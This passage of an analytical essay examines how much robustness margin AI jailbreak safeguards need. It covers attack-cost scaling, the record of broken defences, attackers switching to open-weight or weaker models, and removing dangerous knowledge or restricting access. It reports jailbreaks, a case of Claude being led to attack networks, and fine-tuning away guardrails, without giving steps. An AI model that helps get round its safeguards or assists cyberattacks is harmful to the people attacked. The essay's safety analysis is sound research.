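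FAR.AI's random search and AISI's adaptive methods have shown that automated attacks already work. But there is no good estimate of how fast the cost of attacking the strongest commercial models is falling, and the size of the margin depends on that rate.

Gleave described experiments in 2024 that show why defenders might struggle to keep up. His team attacked small models that sorted text into categories, such as spam and ordinary email. The attack success rate rose predictably with the computing power the attackers used. Making the models about a thousand times larger helped on some tasks, and cut the attack success rate on spam from around 90% to 10%, but it was a very inefficient way to gain robustness.

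Adversarial training worked better. When the researchers doubled the computing they used for it, an attacker also needed about twice as much to succeed as often as before. But the defence took orders of magnitude more computing than the attack. If a defence costs 1,000 times as much as the attack, forcing the attacker to spend $10,000 instead of $1,000 raises the developer's bill from $1 million to $10 million. Gleave added that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets, so he thought scale left the overall balance about the same.

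Defences can get cheaper too. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers added only about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, and Gleave's small models had no such protection. Developers can also run automated attacks themselves before a release and keep updating the safeguards afterwards. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with a new version after three months and released a further version two months after that. For such a model, the margin has to last only until the developer next improves its safeguards, so falling attack costs are a better argument for frequent retesting than for a huge margin at launch.

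*Illusory Safety* (2025), an earlier study from FAR.AI, stresses that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model or effectively restrict who uses it. The model's safeguards would therefore have to withstand every later improvement in attacks. But people can remove those safeguards, so making jailbreaks harder can't give the developer a sufficient margin against future attacks.

### Strong defences have often failed later

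Researchers in adversarial machine learning have seen many promising defences fail. Gleave, using a count by Nicholas Carlini, said there were about 10,000 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, and that nobody had solved the problem. Defences against jailbreaks have a similar history. By December 2025, AISI had broken every system whose safeguards it attacked. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme failed to find a universal jailbreak of one classifier system, but outside experts then found one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) presents Fable 5 as another quick failure.

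If developers regularly overestimate their safeguards, they should add a margin to correct for the error. Suppose a model needs to resist skilled attackers for 100 hours, and the developer estimates from its tests that the model will last 500. If outside attackers broke the developer's earlier models in a tenth of the time it had estimated, a better estimate is 50 hours. The developer would have to demonstrate 1,000 hours in tests to expect 100 in practice.

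The factor of ten is the weak point in this example. The record clearly shows that defences fail, but it rarely includes a comparison of the effort a developer predicted with the effort an attacker needed. Without that comparison, the same record could support a factor of two or a factor of 100.

People also count very different events as failures. If AISI breaks one system in ten minutes and another in seven hours, both count as broken, though the second is much better protected. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* concludes that jailbreaking hosted models has become much harder but is still possible. The bypass of Fable 5 was narrow, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak when Schneier wrote. Successful attacks also get more attention than failed ones, which makes the record look worse than it is.

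Developers leave some gaps open on purpose. In spring 2026, the security firm LayerX found a way to get Claude to attack a computer network and reported it to Anthropic. The gap was still open weeks later, according to The Spokesman-Review, which noted that closing it could also stop companies from testing their own networks. Such a case shows that a developer accepted a risk, perhaps mistakenly, but it isn't evidence that the developer misjudged how strong its safeguards were.

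### Other models already give much of the same help

Stamos's group and Moussouris both argue that restricting one model achieves little when attackers can use others. Anthropic used the same argument to defend Fable 5 in June. The argument is weaker the more the newest model adds to what attackers can already do with other models.

Suppose 100 people attempt an attack, and each has an 8% chance of success using an open-weight model. A frontier model would raise that chance to 10%, but only ten of them get past its safeguards, and the other 90 use the open-weight model. The expected number of successful attacks is 8.2, and making bypasses ten times rarer reduces it by about 2%, to 8.02. If the open-weight model instead gives only a 1% chance, the same improvement reduces the expected number by more than 40%, from 1.9 to 1.09.

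By the 2026 estimates, open models are close behind closed ones, at least in cyber security. AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. The IBM article from July describes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as on par with Mythos on benchmarks. That claim deserves some caution, since a model can match another on benchmarks and still do worse in a long, difficult attack.

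AISI estimates that safeguards on a new model keep its cyber skills away from attackers for about half a year. That could be valuable if defenders use the time to find and repair flaws. Governments could try to lengthen the period by restricting open models, but they would meet resistance. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50 companies signed a letter this summer arguing that open-weight models are essential to American leadership in AI.

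None of these estimates covers biological weapons, where the possible harm is greatest and the argument that attackers have substitutes may fail. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant capabilities he could not find anywhere else. Outsiders would need to test versions of several models without safeguards to confirm this.

Small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If each new model adds 20% to the risk from the models already available, ten releases multiply the risk by about six, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own model was only slightly more dangerous than the ones before it. Comparing a new model with existing ones therefore can't replace an absolute limit on risk.

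### Attackers can choose the weakest model

Drawing on its July 2026 tests, FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that attackers refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the least secure of the capable models they can reach.

Suppose there are four equally capable models, and an attacker tries two at random before giving up. He succeeds if either has weak safeguards.

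| Weak models among the four | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 83% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 0% |

With two weak models and two strong ones on the market, making the strong ones ten times more robust leaves an attacker's chance of success at 83%. Fixing one weak model cuts it to 50%. If the attacker knows which models are weak, perhaps from a public ranking, he succeeds every time until someone has fixed all of them.

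The example assumes that the weak models are as useful to him as the strong ones, which isn't always true. Anthropic says Fable 5's underlying model stands out for its cyber skills, and an attacker who wants those skills gains little by switching to a weaker model. The developer of the most capable model therefore has the best reason to protect it well, whatever its competitors do.

Safeguards at one company also have some effect on attackers who turn to other companies' models. FAR.AI points out that these attackers may give up, settle for something less harmful, or draw attention to themselves as they try one model after another. No developer would improve its safeguards if each waited for the weakest to improve first.

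FAR.AI concludes that all developers need a shared minimum standard. It suggests governments could require this standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test most closely. For capabilities that several companies offer, a shared standard would probably prevent more harm than another tenfold improvement at Anthropic or OpenAI. It would not cover open-weight models. The head of one AI security company told the New York Times that people can now use a phone to remove such a model's guardrails.

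### Defenders and scientists lose useful tools

Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day, and Moussouris argues that a model cannot be good at this work without also being useful to attackers. She has seen broad restrictions backfire before. In the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies shipped browsers with weak encryption that attackers could break. In 2013, an international agreement on "intrusion software" was worded so broadly that it would have delayed sharing information about new vulnerabilities. She spent years helping to renegotiate it.

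Many in the industry want to give defenders more access. The signatories of a letter that OpenAI published in August 2026 asked frontier AI companies to provide models, money and training, especially to under-resourced teams that protect critical infrastructure.

This argument is in tension with the one about substitutes. If open-weight models are good enough for attackers, they should be good enough for defenders too, who would then lose little when Fable 5 refuses to help. One defender responds in SC Media that defenders have to follow policies that attackers can ignore. A hospital may forbid its staff to use a Chinese model that a criminal can download. This is plausible, but its importance depends on how many defenders have no good alternative, which nobody seems to have measured.

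Developers can hinder defenders less by making classifiers more accurate or by giving vetted professionals a less restricted model. Moussouris objected in July that most of the organisations that need help would never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic has since widened access, which somewhat weakens her objection, but a small organisation without security staff may still find it hard to apply.

Scientists face the same problem, because a classifier that blocks every question about dangerous pathogens or toxins would obstruct medical research. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which researchers can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxins in snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Delays to such research could also lead to deaths, though these would be far less visible than deaths from an attack.

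These objections are strong against a wide classifier margin but much weaker against a large robustness margin. Defenders and scientists lose nothing when a developer makes its classifiers harder to fool without blocking more legitimate work.

### A margin that nobody can demonstrate

A company can't reasonably make release depend on a test it can't carry out. Anthropic has said something close to this about perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and its old sixfold buffer for dangerous capabilities had the same problem. Whether the objection applies to a robustness margin depends on the margin's size.

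Suppose a model should resist skilled attackers for 100 hours on average. Demonstrating a tenfold margin takes about 3,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak, or less than four weeks for 20 people working 40 hours a week. A hundredfold margin takes 30,000 hours, or almost nine months for the same team. Anthropic released Fable 5 and two successors in less than six months, so the model would be out of date before the test ended.

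Testers can therefore check for a tenfold margin over a modest requirement, at least against attackers about as skilled as they are, but they usually can't check for a margin of several orders of magnitude.

A developer's inability to demonstrate safety is no evidence that its model is safe. Littlewood and Strigini listed not deploying as one option for a system that nobody could show to be reliable enough. *Illusory Safety* similarly calls for society to agree on an acceptable level of risk and act before models exceed it. On this view, the burden of proof is on the developer. Someone who thinks that delay is harmful and catastrophe unlikely would put it on those who want to stop the release. Testing safeguards cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about who should have to prove what.

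### Removing or restricting the capability

Rescorla believes that sophisticated users can always get past the safeguards. If so, a developer could make sure that doing so does not enable a catastrophe, either by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model's training or by keeping the most capable model away from the public.

Companies already do the latter sometimes. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a small number of organisations because it could find software vulnerabilities quickly, and OpenAI announced a similar restriction for comparable technology. Some of the employees described by Business Standard think their companies may have to do this again, and others question whether companies should keep training more capable models before safety methods improve. In January 2024, Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* discussed how a company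 could prevent catastrophic misuse without first solving jailbreaks.

Leaving out knowledge is technically harder. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* describes Deep Ignorance, a project whose researchers filtered dangerous material out of the training data. Their models, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), resisted 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the missing knowledge, a far better result than earlier methods had achieved. But the post estimates that those steps cost only about $200.

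The largest models have trillions of parameters, and nobody has rigorously studied how this resistance changes with size. If the cost of retraining grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a one-trillion-parameter model would cost about $29,000 to retrain. That would deter some novices but not a well-funded group.

Retraining is possible only when attackers have the weights or the developer sells a retraining service. *Illusory Safety* warns that someone could use such a service to create an "evil twin" of a commercial model, equally capable but without its safeguards. If a company offers the model only through its own servers and doesn't allow retraining, attackers have to supply the missing knowledge themselves, though a model that can search the web might find some of it.

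Removal also suits some subjects better than others. On cyber security, Moussouris replies that a model that can't recognise flaws can't repair them either, so removing the skill would harm every programmer who uses it. In biology, a developer might be able to leave out a few dangerous topics and keep most of the field, though vaccine and drug researchers would lose some help.

Restricting access preserves the benefits for approved users, but others may soon offer the same capability without restrictions. If AISI's estimate of how long that will take is right, restricting cyber skills delays unrestricted access by four to seven months. People can also gain access to a restricted model by stealing logins or the model's weights.

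The case for removing or restricting capabilities assumes that safeguards will never be strong enough. That is probably true for the strictest risk limits used in other industries, since no feasible test could confirm that a model meets them. It is less clear for attackers of low or moderate skill, because the best safeguards have done well against them. Restriction therefore makes most sense for capabilities that could cause irreversible harm, have few legitimate users and are not available from open models. Some biological skills fit that description much better than ordinary cyber security skills do.

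Anthropic's vetted access for biologists is only a partial safeguard, because the public model still has the restricted knowledge and relies on a classifier to block access to it. An attacker who got past the safeguards would learn much less from a model trained without that knowledge.
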